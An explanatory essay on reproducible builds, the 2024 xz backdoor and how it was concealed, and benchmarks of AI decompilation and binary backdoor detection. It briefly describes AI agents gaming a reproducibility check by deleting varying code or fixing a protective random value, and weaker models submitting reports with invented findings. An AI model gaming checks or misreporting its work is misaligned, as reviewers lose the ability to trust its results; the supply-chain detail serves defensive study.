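A distribution that checks its own packages could hide or miss a problem, so somebody else should check them too. Drexel and colleagues, at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, set up an independent check for Arch Linux, another distribution. Their server looks for new packages every five minutes. A program called rebuilderd, which Debian's service also uses, sends them to one or more computers to rebuild and marks each package good, bad or unknown. It retries bad packages after a delay that grows with each attempt, but doesn't retest good ones until a new version appears. A public website shows the results.

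The verifier first ran on two virtual machines with 16 processor cores each, then on a refurbished PC with 16 GB of memory, though building the largest packages takes at least 32 GB. A regulator could certainly afford this equipment, and so could a university department or a small company.

In the Reproducible Builds project's own tests in November 2023, 75.8% of Arch packages were reproducible, against 95.2% of Debian's. The Swiss verifier failed to reproduce sixteen Arch packages belonging to Certbot, a program that fetches the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The build instructions changed Certbot's version number after the machine had installed a supporting library to match the old number. Arch had therefore built the official packages with a different version of the library from the one its published instructions required. There was no attack, but anyone who relied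 on reading the instructions would have been wrong about which version was used.

The Swiss group traced the other failure to fwupd, a program that updates device firmware on Linux. A script wrote the time into a compressed file. Its developers accepted a fix, which helps every distribution that includes fwupd.

The largest measurement comes from NixOS. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023 and compared them with the binaries NixOS had originally distributed. The builds took 14,296 hours, and more than 99% of the packages still compiled. Apart from a drop in 2020, between 69% and 91% were identical to the originals, and the share tended to rise. A later study by the same researchers found up to 93% for 2024, according to the Reproducible Builds project's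 June 2026 report.

The 2020 drop came from an update to pip, the tool that installs Python packages, which changed how it prepared files. The share of Python packages that matched fell to 6%, but was above 98% by April 2023. Haskell packages stayed around 60% because of a long-standing problem in the Haskell compiler. A rule that only blocks individual packages would therefore punish many maintainers for a fault they can't fix.

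To find out how often dates were to blame, Malka and colleagues searched the differences for "2024", because they did all their rebuilding that year and none of the original builds dated from it. About 15% of the packages they could analyse contained it. Together, their automatic searches explained only about a fifth of the failures. Many of the remaining causes presumably affect only a few packages each, which would explain why the last few per cent take so long. Recording the build environment precisely doesn't remove every difference either. According to *Nix* (2026), researchers could recreate 99.99% of NixOS's past build environments, but people must still fix the remaining differences in the output case by case.

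The NixOS figures support Debian's choice to check packages when they enter. On average, about 20% of new packages weren't reproducible when they first appeared, whereas only 0.6% of packages stopped being reproducible between one date and the next. The figures also suggest that, without a rule, packages become reproducible largely by chance. Of 100 fixes that the researchers picked at random, 93 didn't mention reproducibility, and 76 were routine updates that happened to remove the problem.

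Both distributions control how they build their packages. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, lets developers upload files they built themselves, and Cannon observes that it has no defined way to make builds reproducible. According to the Reproducible Builds project's July 2026 report, Jens Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular PyPI releases using two rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of the rebuilds from one tool and 19.1% from the other were identical to the published files. The researchers also wrote a program that accepted far more of the rebuilds by ignoring differences that its rules class as harmless. Users would have to trust those rules, whereas anyone can check that two files are identical.

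Software that was once reproducible can also stop being so. In another study from the July report, Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions, published since 2018, that the app store F-Droid had once reproduced. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched the originals, so about 78% of the total could be reproduced again. Most of the versions that no longer built needed a component that was no longer available. Anyone who requires reproducible builds for software that will run for decades should also require an archive of the tools needed to build it.

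### What a match proves

Let s be the source code, X the complete set of build tools with their settings, and P the package that people download. In the notation used for Wheeler's method, a bit-for-bit match between P and a rebuilt package shows that P = c(s, X), meaning that P came from this source code and these tools.

A match rules out that somebody changed the program between s and P. But as with Wheeler's method, the equation still holds if s contains a backdoor. It also holds if X contains one, as Thompson's compiler did, since the rebuilder installs the same tools. Somebody may also have altered s, the source release Debian received, after it left the developers' shared repository. Debian's orig-check service, described in the project's report for December 2025, tries to regenerate those releases.

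A mismatch may come from an intruder, a clock difference or a mistake like the one in Certbot, so somebody has to investigate it. A match can also become outdated. In May, a developer's own rebuilder failed to reproduce Arch's package of grep, a text search tool, although Arch's rebuilder listed it as reproducible. The build downloaded translations from the internet, and these had since changed. The developer suggested retesting reproducible packages at increasing intervals.

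Users also have to trust whoever reports the match, but they can reduce that risk by checking with several rebuilders. In a June demonstration, a Debian system checked each package with two independent rebuilders and refused to install it unless enough of them had reproduced the package and everything it depended on. An intruder would then have to compromise the rebuilders as well as Debian. Few people are likely to set this up by hand, so most of the benefit will come when such checks are a standard part of installing software.

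### Thirteen years of patches

Reproducible builds are older than Debian's effort. In the 1990s the company Cygnus made its versions of GCC and related tools reproducible, but later developers didn't maintain this, and others had to fix some of the same faults again. When people raised the idea on Debian's mailing lists in the 2000s, many thought it couldn't be done. Bitcoin's developers made their builds reproducible in 2011 because they feared somebody would alter the program to steal money, and the privacy browser Tor followed in 2013. That summer Jérémy Bobbio, a Debian developer known as Lunar, organised a discussion about doing the same for a whole distribution.

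*Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that 24% of Debian's packages were reproducible in September 2013 and 67% by January 2014. The figure rose because developers had fixed a few tools that nearly every package uses. Reaching about 96% took most of the following decade, and Debian introduced the rule in 2026, nearly thirteen years after the first count. It could do so because so few packages would fail. A government that imposed the same rule on an unprepared industry would start nearer to 24%, or to PyPI's 15%.

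The work has produced thousands of patches to hundreds of projects, according to Drexel and colleagues. It is still going on. In May 2026 alone, Lamb (2026), one of the project's main contributors, wrote at least 19 patches, each for a different program. That month, another developer had to upload several Debian packages on their maintainers' behalf because patches had been waiting for over a year. In *What happened with reproducible builds*, Bernhard M. Wiedemann (2026) describes spending "a significant share" of two years on the distribution openSUSE and its commercial sibling.

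AI could take over much of this work, but the research published so far deals mainly with packages that fail to build at all. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) tests whether models can repair such packages. The model reads and edits the files, sends the package to a build service and uses the result in its next attempt. *EvidenT* (2026) presents an agent for similar repairs that keeps the evidence from earlier failures. Neither paper is about packages that build successfully but differ when rebuilt. Researchers had an automatic method for those in 2022, which adapted common patches from a database. The Reproducible Builds project's reports for May to July still list patches package by package under people's names, though those people may well have used AI to write them.

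There is no obvious reason why current models couldn't do this. The task comes with an automatic test (build twice and compare), and diffoscope shows where the builds differ. But the test is easy to cheat. An agent could make a package reproducible by deleting the part that varies, or by replacing a random number that protects a key with a constant, which is the mistake Wheeler warned about. People would still have to read the patches, although most are short.

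### If the input were a prompt

All of this assumes that the build starts from source code. If people asked a model for a binary and kept only the request, a rebuilder would have to run the model again and get the same bytes.

A rebuilder would need a record of the prompt, the hidden instructions that the company adds to it, every file the model read, and the reply from every tool or website it used, since these can change just as grep's translations did. The rebuilder would also need the model's exact weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the record must also include the random seed and the settings that control the choice.

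Even that may not be enough. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (−10¹⁶ + 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but −10¹⁶ + (10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0, because the format can't store 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it down. Graphics chips split long sums among many processors, and how they split them can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests arrive at the same moment. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything after it may change too. This is the parallelism problem from the table, and the remedy is again to fix the order of calculation, which usually slows the computation.

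Engineers can solve that problem, but access to the model is harder, because the companies with the leading models don't release the weights and they withdraw old versions. A withdrawn model would be a missing component, like those that stopped F-Droid's apps from building. An outsider could repeat the run years later only if the model's weights were downloadable.

When nobody can repeat a run, a trustworthy record of it is the next best evidence. Kettle, a system that André Arko and Amean Asad published in May, builds software in a sealed area of a processor. The processor then signs a statement listing the source code, tools and environment used and the files produced. The same approach could in principle record a prompt, a model and a binary. Users would then rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of repeating the work themselves. An ordinary log kept by the AI company would be weaker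 evidence. Colin Winter pointed out on the project's mailing list in July that the record-keeping article of the EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs, but not in a form that lets outsiders check that nobody has changed them.

Even if rerunning the model on the same prompt produced the same code, a reviewer who had read the prompt would still not know exactly what the program does. It is much simpler to keep the source code the model writes and start the reproducible build from that. It then doesn't matter whether the model would write the same code again, just as it doesn't matter whether a human programmer would.

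## The xz backdoor of 2024

Building from source code gives little protection if reviewers read one copy and build machines use another. This happened in early 2024 with xz, a small set of compression tools that many Linux distributions rely on. Anyone could read its repository, which holds the project's files and their change history online. But distributions built xz from a separately packaged release, and the person who packaged it had added a few lines, absent from the repository, that planted a backdoor. The backdoor reached Debian's unstable and testing sections and pre-release versions of Fedora before a programmer noticed that logins had become half a second slower.

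### Two years of useful work

Lasse Collin had maintained xz as an unpaid hobby since the 2000s. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a first small patch in October 2021. The second, a month later, fixed what looked like a reproducible-build problem. Other people then complained by email that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. Many of their addresses never appeared anywhere else online, so the attacker probably invented the senders. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role.

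By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. Cox finds nothing wrong with the early patches even in retrospect. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, point to one suspicious change from November 2021 that replaced a function in a different project with a less secure version. The change was in plain source code and that project's maintainers approved it, but nobody knows whether it was related to xz.

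### What people could read

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added test files to the repository. A compression library needs such files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles them properly. Two of them contained the backdoor's disguised machine code. According to the project's notes, written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of the test files by hand, byte by byte, so there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves".

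The next day Jia Tan published xz 5.6.0. Its release archive included a build script with fewer than 30 added lines, which moved the hidden code from the test files into the library during the build. The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which starts and supervises programs on Linux. Systemd used xz's library. On an affected server, an attacker with the right private key could run any command without logging in.

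| Layer | What people could read | What they couldn't readily read | Who could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | C source code, history of changes | Contents of the two test files | Collin, other contributors, anyone online |
| Release archive | The altered build script | The same two files | Anyone, but mainly each distribution's packagers |
| Build | The distribution's instructions and logs | What the disguised script did as it ran | The packagers and anyone who repeated the build |
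| Binary | Machine code, with specialist tools | Where the extra code came from | Anyone who installed it |

The packagers had the best chance of catching the difference between the archive and the repository. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Kekäläinen (2025) concludes that even a diligent Debian packager could not reasonably have done so, because archives normally differ so much from their repositories. For xz 5.8.1, a later and clean release, he found more than 80,000 lines in the archive that the repository lacks. Some are documentation, but most are build scripts generated by Autotools, a set of programs that adapts many C projects to different computers. These scripts are so convoluted that the malicious lines looked normal. Kekäläinen found only one clue in the altered file, a version number of 30 where ordinary copies had 3 or 5.

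Jia Tan also sabotaged code that people could easily read, adding a typo on 28 February to a short C program that tests whether a computer supports a Linux security feature called Landlock. The typo kept the test from compiling, so the build always treated the feature as missing. Collin is listed as the person who committed the change, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the typo. A single oversight doesn't show how often reviewers miss such things, but this one was in a small change to ordinary source code.

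### How Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, noticed that logins on his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time. A memory-checking tool had also reported odd errors. He was not reviewing xz at the time. In his announcement, Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he reports that a refused login took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. He recorded what the processor did in each case, found where the two runs diverged, and traced the delay to xz's library.

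Freund at first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package. He could check because the source code and build files were public. Both Debian's copy of the release archive and the one on xz's own download page contained a line that was missing from xz's repository. He traced that line to the two test files. The repository's history showed who had added them and when, and that the same person had replaced them after testers reported errors. Freund concluded that this person was either involved or had a badly compromised computer, which he thought less likely.

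He did this even though, as he put it, he was not a security researcher. If xz had been a closed product, he could still have found the slow code in the binary, but he would have had no repository to compare it with and would have had to ask the vendor where the code came from. The signatures on the releases also helped afterwards by letting people separate Collin's releases from the attacker's, as Cox notes in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*.

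Freund reported the backdoor to Debian on 28 March and to the public a day later. Others had come close to finding it after 4 March, when Red Hat's distributions began to show the same memory errors. Jia Tan published a false fix, then replaced the two test files, saying the new ones would be easier to reproduce. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write that only luck and manual review have stopped known backdoors of this kind, and that open-source projects still lack systematic defences. They propose an automatic check that runs the old and new versions of a program and looks for unusual new behaviour. They say it would probably have stopped three earlier attacks, but they did not test it on xz.

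### Why a rebuild would have matched

An independent rebuilder using the same release archive and build tools as Debian would have extracted the same malicious code from the test files and produced an identical package, including the backdoor. Debian's 2026 rule would therefore not have blocked the package. Lins and colleagues write that a reproducible build that starts from a compromised archive "does not help".

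Checking the signatures would not have helped either, because they were genuine. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin's statement on the project's website, confirms that Jia Tan both created and signed the two tampered releases.

### Malka's comparison

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) argues that reproducibility could still have exposed the attack. Malka, a NixOS developer who also led the large rebuilding study of that distribution, suggests building xz twice in the same way, once from the release archive and once from a snapshot of the repository. If the extra files in the archive are harmless, the two builds should be identical. A difference means something in the archive has changed the program.

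Release archives often differ from their repositories for good reasons. The maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, calls this a feature, because an archive can include ready-made manuals and build scripts. Comparing the archive with the repository directly would be simpler than comparing the binaries, but someone would have to read 80,000 generated lines. Comparing the binaries avoids this because it ignores any difference that doesn't affect the program.

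NixOS developers usually prefer repository snapshots. They couldn't use one for xz, because building from the repository requires Autotools, and building Autotools requires xz. Malka's solution is to build xz from the archive first, then rebuild it from the repository once Autotools is available.

Malka tried this on a clean version, and the two libraries matched. They also matched on the version with the backdoor, because the malicious script did nothing unless it found signs that it was running inside a Debian or Fedora-style package build. The libraries differed only when he changed a setting to imitate a Fedora-style build. The one built from the archive was then 258 KB, and the one built from the repository was 210 KB. In a footnote he concedes that the check would not have revealed the backdoor on NixOS, and that his title is "a little bit catchy".

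The failed attempt weakens his argument less than it seems to. The library on NixOS didn't contain the backdoor, so the comparison correctly found no difference. If Debian had made the same comparison on its own build machines when it imported xz 5.6.0 on 26 February, it should have found a difference a month before Freund found the backdoor. But the result also means that each distribution has to do this check itself, under the conditions in which it builds its own packages.

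The method also needs packages that build reproducibly. Xz did on all 17 dates that Malka sampled between 2017 and 2023, but on 12 of those dates one or two other packages in NixOS's basic set failed to build reproducibly, including the compiler GCC until 2021. A compromised xz from the first build could also, in theory, tamper with the second, which is a version of Thompson's problem. Malka considers this too complicated to be likely.

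An attacker who expected the comparison could put the malicious lines in the repository as well, so that both builds would contain the backdoor and match. Readers of the news site LWN disagreed about whether this would have worked. mdeslaur (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, thought that nobody would have noticed the lines in the repository and that the mismatch made them easy to spot. Another reader replied that the attacker had presumably kept them out because a change there would be more visible. The Landlock typo supports the first view, since it was in the repository and Collin apparently missed it. Even so, the comparison would have made the attack riskier, because Jia Tan would have had to publish the trigger as a separate change, with a name and date on it, where Collin could read it without tens of thousands of generated lines around it.

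### What distributions changed

The first responses took hours or days. Debian went back to an older version of xz on 28 March and rebuilt its build machines two days later, in case the backdoor had spread to them. Arch Linux began building xz from the repository, and the operating system Haiku switched to repository snapshots. Systemd's developers had already removed its dependency on xz's library on 5 March, but the distributions had not yet received that change. Collin published clean releases on 29 May 2024. He left the malicious test files in the repository's history, where they are harmless without the script.

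Broader change has been slower. In April 2024, Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 came directly from the archive that a hosting site generates automatically from the repository. The researchers couldn't work out where the source code for nine of the packages had come from.

As of October 2025, according to Kekäläinen, Debian still didn't require packagers to keep their work in a repository, and about 7% of packages had no repository on Debian's own server. He knew of no Debian system that checked whether the source code it held matched what the original developers had published. Debian's orig-check service has since begun to do this, but the rule of May 2026 does not cover it.

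NixOS developers discussed the problem in a forum thread, *Reconsider reusing upstream tarballs*, where one participant suggested checking an archive against the repository after the build, much as Malka does. Malka also submitted his comparison to the project as a proof of concept. The recipe for xz 5.8.1 in Nixpkgs, the NixOS package collection, still downloads the uploaded archive, but it also regenerates the build scripts. Regenerating them is not enough protection on its own, because Autotools generates the scripts partly from the file that Jia Tan altered.

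### Opaque files inside readable source

Xz would have satisfied a rule that developers must publish their source code. All its C code was public, and so were the tampered archive and the two test files. A more useful rule would define which files count as readable.

Generated scripts are text, but people don't write them and, in practice, don't read them. It makes more sense to treat them like binaries, so that developers publish what they generated the scripts from and others regenerate them and compare the results. PostgreSQL, the project Freund works on, does this for its whole release archive, so anyone can confirm that the archive came from the repository.

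Test files are harder, because a compression library needs damaged and unusual ones. Lins and colleagues recommend storing the commands that create the files instead of the files, and running those commands before each test. When people must write the bytes by hand, they can explain them in comments, as in the source file of Guix's 357-byte seed.

Another option is to accept that some files will stay opaque and keep them away from the program. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running each phase of a build in isolation, so that the step that compiles the library can't open the test files. This would have kept the backdoor out of xz without the packager having to suspect Jia Tan or understand the script. Isolation would also be easier to require than careful reading, because a machine can enforce it on every build.

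People can also inspect the binary itself. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had AI models describe the changes between the compiled libraries of xz 5.4.7 and 5.6.0 without the source code. GPT-5 classified the changes as malicious whether it worked from its own descriptions or from those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini did so only when it worked from GPT-5's descriptions. The xz backdoor was already well known by then, and the models' training data may have included accounts of it, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar backdoor.

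## Recovering readable code from a binary

GPT-5 recognised the changes to xz as malicious from the binaries alone. If AI could do that reliably with unfamiliar programs, people might not need to keep source code, because a tool could reconstruct readable code from the binary whenever somebody wanted it. If models start writing binaries directly, as Musk predicts, reconstruction will be the only way to get readable code.

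The leading models are already good at working out what a binary does, but compiling a program permanently removes some information. Reconstructed code can compile and pass every test supplied with it while still behaving differently from the original.

### What compilation destroys

From the binary of the library's fine calculator, a decompiler would produce something like this:

```
int FUN_00101139(int param_1) {
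    int iVar1;
    if (param_1 < 1) return 0;
    iVar1 = param_1 * 20;
    if (500 < iVar1) iVar1 = 500;
    return iVar1;
}
```

The arithmetic is right, but nothing shows that the function calculates a library fine. It could just as well calculate parcel postage by weight. The decompiler named the function after its address in memory and numbered the variables.

Larger programs also lose their types. Programmers group related values into records with named fields, such as a borrower's name, address and balance. The machine code keeps only each field's distance from the start of the record. Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler, might show `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, meaning the four-byte value stored 40 bytes after the address `a1`. This value could be the borrower's balance or the eleventh number in a list.

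To make programs faster, compilers also change their structure. They copy short functions into the places that use them, write out the steps of a loop several times in a row, and delete code that has no effect. Five short functions can end up as one long one. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey and test of how well language models recover source code, calls compilation "inherently destructive" for these reasons.

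Different source code can also compile to the same binary. If the programmer had written `days_late * 4 * 5`, or used an `if` statement for the cap, an optimising compiler would usually have generated the same instructions. The binary would also be identical if the comment about the price of a paperback had instead said that the cap was temporary and should be removed after the trial period. A librarian considering raising the cap needs to know which comment was there, and no future model could work that out from the binary.

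Models can guess some of what is missing. If an error message elsewhere in the program mentions overdue books, a model could reasonably rename `param_1` to `days_late`. Such guesses are often right, but the reader sees only the name, not the reason for choosing it.

### Rice's theorem

There is also a mathematical limit on working out what programs do. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, such as accepting a certain secret password. This holds for any such property that some programs have and others lack. Formally, let φₚ be the function that program p computes, undefined wherever p never finishes. If S contains some but not all computable functions, no algorithm can decide for every p whether φₚ is in S.

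No checker can always tell whether a login program accepts the secret password. For any program M and input w, someone could write a new program that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then runs a login program that accepts the password. The new program accepts the password exactly when M finishes on w. A checker that worked on every program could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes on any given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

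This theorem, which people sometimes cite as a reason not to rely on analysing binaries, limits the analysis of source code in exactly the same way. It is about behaviour, and a program behaves the same whichever form people study. The theorem also allows a lot of practical analysis, since a tool may answer "don't know" for some programs, and engineers can prove properties of particular programs, including their binaries.

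The theorem does mean that no general procedure can confirm that reconstructed code always behaves like the original. Researchers therefore usually run both on a sample of inputs and compare the results, and how much they learn depends on the sample.

### Reconstructions that pass every test

Traditional decompilers mark what they can't determine. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, writes `undefined4` for a four-byte value of unknown type. The output is ugly and often won't compile. Newer systems use a language model to tidy it up or to write C directly from the machine instructions. Researchers have mostly judged these systems by whether the code compiles and passes a few supplied tests.

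Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, built a stricter check called Decompile-Diverge. For each function, it works as follows:

1. Generate a small program that can feed inputs to the original function.
2. Run a fuzzer, a tool that keeps varying the inputs and saves those that reach new parts of the code.
3. Put the reconstructed function in the original's place and run it on the saved inputs.
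4. Compare the returned values, the memory that each version wrote to and the program's global variables.

A reconstruction counts as matching only if it agrees with the original on every saved input. It could still differ on some other input, so the matching rates are upper limits.

The check covered 3,089 functions. Of these, 2,511 came from four collections that researchers already used to test decompilers, 291 from libraries on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 287 from programs with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues tested eight systems based on language models, alongside plain Ghidra and Hex-Rays. One of the eight, GLM-5.2, is a general-purpose model with downloadable weights, and they tested it in two roles. None of the eight used a leading closed model.

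Three of the four older collections came with tests. In those three, 12,133 reconstructions passed every supplied test, but 4.9% of them behaved differently from the original on the new inputs. In about three quarters of these cases, the function returned or stored a wrong result without crashing, so a user would have had no warning.

One of the functions, decode6, converts a cell's number into its position on a grid. It numbers the cells in vertical bands six columns wide, and the last band may have a different width. For cell 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, the original gives column 12, row 6. A system called SK2Decompile produced a clean-looking version that gives column 8, row −2. Its mistake was to use one variable both for the normal band width, 6, and for the width of the last band:

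| Step | Original | SK2Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| Full bands before cell 100 | 100 ÷ (8 × 6) = 2, ignoring the remainder | the same |
| Width of the last band | 16 − 2 × 6 = 4 | 4, which replaces the 6 |
| Cells in the earlier bands | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
| Place within the last band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| Column | 2 × 6 + remainder of 4 ÷ 4 = 12 | 2 × 4 + remainder of 36 ÷ 4 = 8 |
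| Row | 7 − 4 ÷ 4 = 6 | 7 − 36 ÷ 4 = −2 |

There is no row −2, so a program that used this result could read or overwrite unrelated memory. The ten supplied tests missed the mistake because none of them reached the last band.

Another system, LLM4Decompile, made a subtler error in the same function. The original divides the cell number by the size of a band and compares the result with the number of full bands. LLM4Decompile's version multiplies instead. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but on a very large grid the product is too big for a 64-bit number. This version also passed all ten tests. On 100 generated inputs, SK2Decompile's version was right for 70 and LLM4Decompile's for 66, while the raw output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays was right for all 100.

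### Better-looking code, worse copies

The differences were larger on the GitHub functions, which come from working software:

| System | Compiles | Compiles and matches | Compiles but differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile, tidying Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 28% |
| DeGPT with a Qwen model, tidying Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% | 5% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 3% |
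| GLM-5.2, tidying Hex-Rays's output | 80% | 71% | 9% |
| SK2Decompile, tidying Hex-Rays's output | 41% | 32% | 9% |
| GLM-5.2, working from machine instructions | 41% | 28% | 13% |

LLM4Decompile's output compiled most often, but it preserved the behaviour of fewer functions than the Ghidra output it started from. Ghidra's code is almost always right when it compiles, while nearly a third of the LLM4Decompile code that compiles is wrong.

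Liu and colleagues trace many of these errors to details that the models invent. To turn `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)` into ordinary C, a model has to supply a field name and a type that the binary doesn't contain. On the GitHub functions, 53% of the compiled reconstructions with such additions behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without. This doesn't prove that the additions cause the errors, because difficult functions may lead to both. But DeGPT, which makes small edits and leaves most of the placeholders in place, also made few new errors. Placeholders such as `undefined4` also show readers where information is missing.

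The results on vulnerable functions are more worrying for a security auditor. Each of these functions should crash on the input that triggers its known flaw. Of the 183 LLM4Decompile versions that compiled, 25 no longer crashed, and anyone who tested those 25 would have concluded that the flaw didn't exist. None of Ghidra's versions lost the crash, although only 85 compiled. LLM4Decompile still preserved more of the vulnerable functions overall, 38% against Ghidra's 27%, so it would be useful to someone who could check each result another way.

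### Forty-five thousand samples

Kohli and colleagues tested eight methods on a larger scale. They produced 45,000 samples by compiling 500 C functions for nine kinds of processor, at five levels of optimisation, with and without the names that compilers can leave in a binary.

The best method, Agent4Decompile, produced code that compiled and passed the supplied tests for 58% of the samples. The next best reached 35% and the worst 3%. The functions came from ExeBench, the collection that includes decode6, so some of the code that passed probably behaves differently on other inputs. All the methods did worse on heavily optimised code and on code compiled for the small processors common in household devices.

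Agent4Decompile gives the model any compiler errors and failed tests and has it try again. This helps the code run but makes it harder to read. In a separate experiment, Kohli and colleagues found that one round of compiler feedback raised the share of working functions by about a quarter and lowered the readability score by 18%, because the model added defensive code to get the program to compile. Agent4Decompile's output was hardly more readable than the Ghidra output it started from.

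Recovery worked much less well for languages other than C. With one round of compiler feedback, 59% of functions from C binaries worked when reconstructed in C. For binaries compiled from Rust, only 1% worked when reconstructed in Rust and 10% when reconstructed in C. These experiments used fairly small models with downloadable weights, so the leading models would surely score higher. But Rust is popular for new security-sensitive software, and losing its source code would matter more than the C results suggest.

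The study's most useful figure may be a lower one, the 22% of samples for which Agent4Decompile's code compiled back to the same machine code as the original, byte for byte, apart from addresses that the build fills in later. A match shows that the reconstruction is faithful, however it was produced, and anyone can repeat the comparison, as with Debian's packages. But the comparison requires the original compiler and settings, so somebody has to keep the build instructions even if they discard the source code. A match also doesn't show that the names are accurate, because the bytes would still match if a model called the function that calculates fines `loyalty_discount`.

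### Analysts with and without AI

Imperfect reconstructed code can still help a person understand a program. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recorded 24 experts and 24 novices for 109 hours in total as they studied two small programs, of 427 and 461 lines, without the source code. Each participant had AI help with one program, chosen at random, and worked on the other without it. They used a commercial decompiler, couldn't run the programs, and had to explain in writing how to access a protected file. The researchers scored each explanation out of 8.

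AI help nearly doubled the rate at which novices gained points, to about the level of the experts. The experts benefited little. With AI they finished standard algorithms faster, since a model recognises these immediately, but they spent longer on two functions specific to the program. Backdoors are more likely to be in program-specific code than in standard algorithms.

The AI sometimes misled participants. It told three of them that a program had a buffer overflow, a flaw the program didn't have. They spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned, and all three reported the flaw in their written answers. The more often participants asked the AI to look for vulnerabilities, the lower they tended to score. Participants who worked out more names and types themselves tended to understand more, but names and types that the AI filled in made no measurable difference.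 Overall, AI help didn't make misunderstandings more common. They appeared in 20 of the 96 explanations, 10 written with AI help and 10 without.

Even experts needed more than an hour for each program, and their average scores were 5.4 and 4.2. At that pace, an expert would spend about 250 hours on the 100,000 lines of the AI-written C compiler that Jones examined, and would understand only part of it. People reading ordinary source code also miss things, but few organisations could afford to have people audit software from binaries alone.

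### AI working alone

The AI models in that study were from the generation of GPT-4o, which is now old. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later gave the same two programs to nine newer models, with no person involved. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the ten best people on each. These three models took around 11 minutes per program, while those people averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

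Seventeen runs by the weaker models scored zero. In most of these, the model made no more than two real attempts to examine the program, then submitted a full report with invented findings.

Finding a backdoor in a large program is harder than explaining a small program. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe BinaryAudit, a benchmark they made with a specialist who had found malicious code in Polish trains. They added simple backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled the programs, and removed the names. They also included some clean binaries. An AI agent with free analysis tools then had to say whether a binary contained a backdoor and, in most tasks, identify the function containing it.

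In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function, saw that it ran a system command, and decided that this was normal for that kind of program. It never checked the source of the command, which was a message that anyone on the network could send. In another task, Gemini 3 Pro reported a backdoor in code that only read a number from the program's settings. Across all models, 28% of checks on clean binaries produced a false alarm.

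The benchmark's results page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists a best detection rate of 49%, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro with false alarms on 17% of clean binaries. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting, has a detection rate of 46% and no false alarms, but the benchmark's 33 tasks are too few to show that its real false alarm rate is close to zero.

False alarms matter because backdoors are rare. If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor and an auditor checked 100,000 programs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the auditor would find 49 of the 100 backdoors and get about 17,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, which would mean at most one false alarm in the same batch.

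### How fast the scores are rising

The newest model on BinaryAudit's results page is GPT-5.4, so the benchmark's scores are out of date. The best score rose from 21%, for a model released in March 2025, to 49%, for one released in February 2026.

More recent scores come from SRE-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026). It is built from 19 programs that specialists wrote from scratch and never published, so they could not have been in any model's training data. The programs average about 17,000 lines, and different build settings and protections turn them into 262 binaries. Each binary comes with six automatically marked tasks, such as decoding files in an unknown format or undoing the damage done by malware.

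GPT-5.5 completed all six tasks for 3.8% of the binaries, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 31.5%. GPT-6 Astra completed them for 82.3% of the binaries for which it gave a gradable answer. It was also cheaper and faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, averaging $13.50 and 18 minutes per binary. Without safety restrictions and spending limits, it completed 88% of the binaries in a single attempt and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts.

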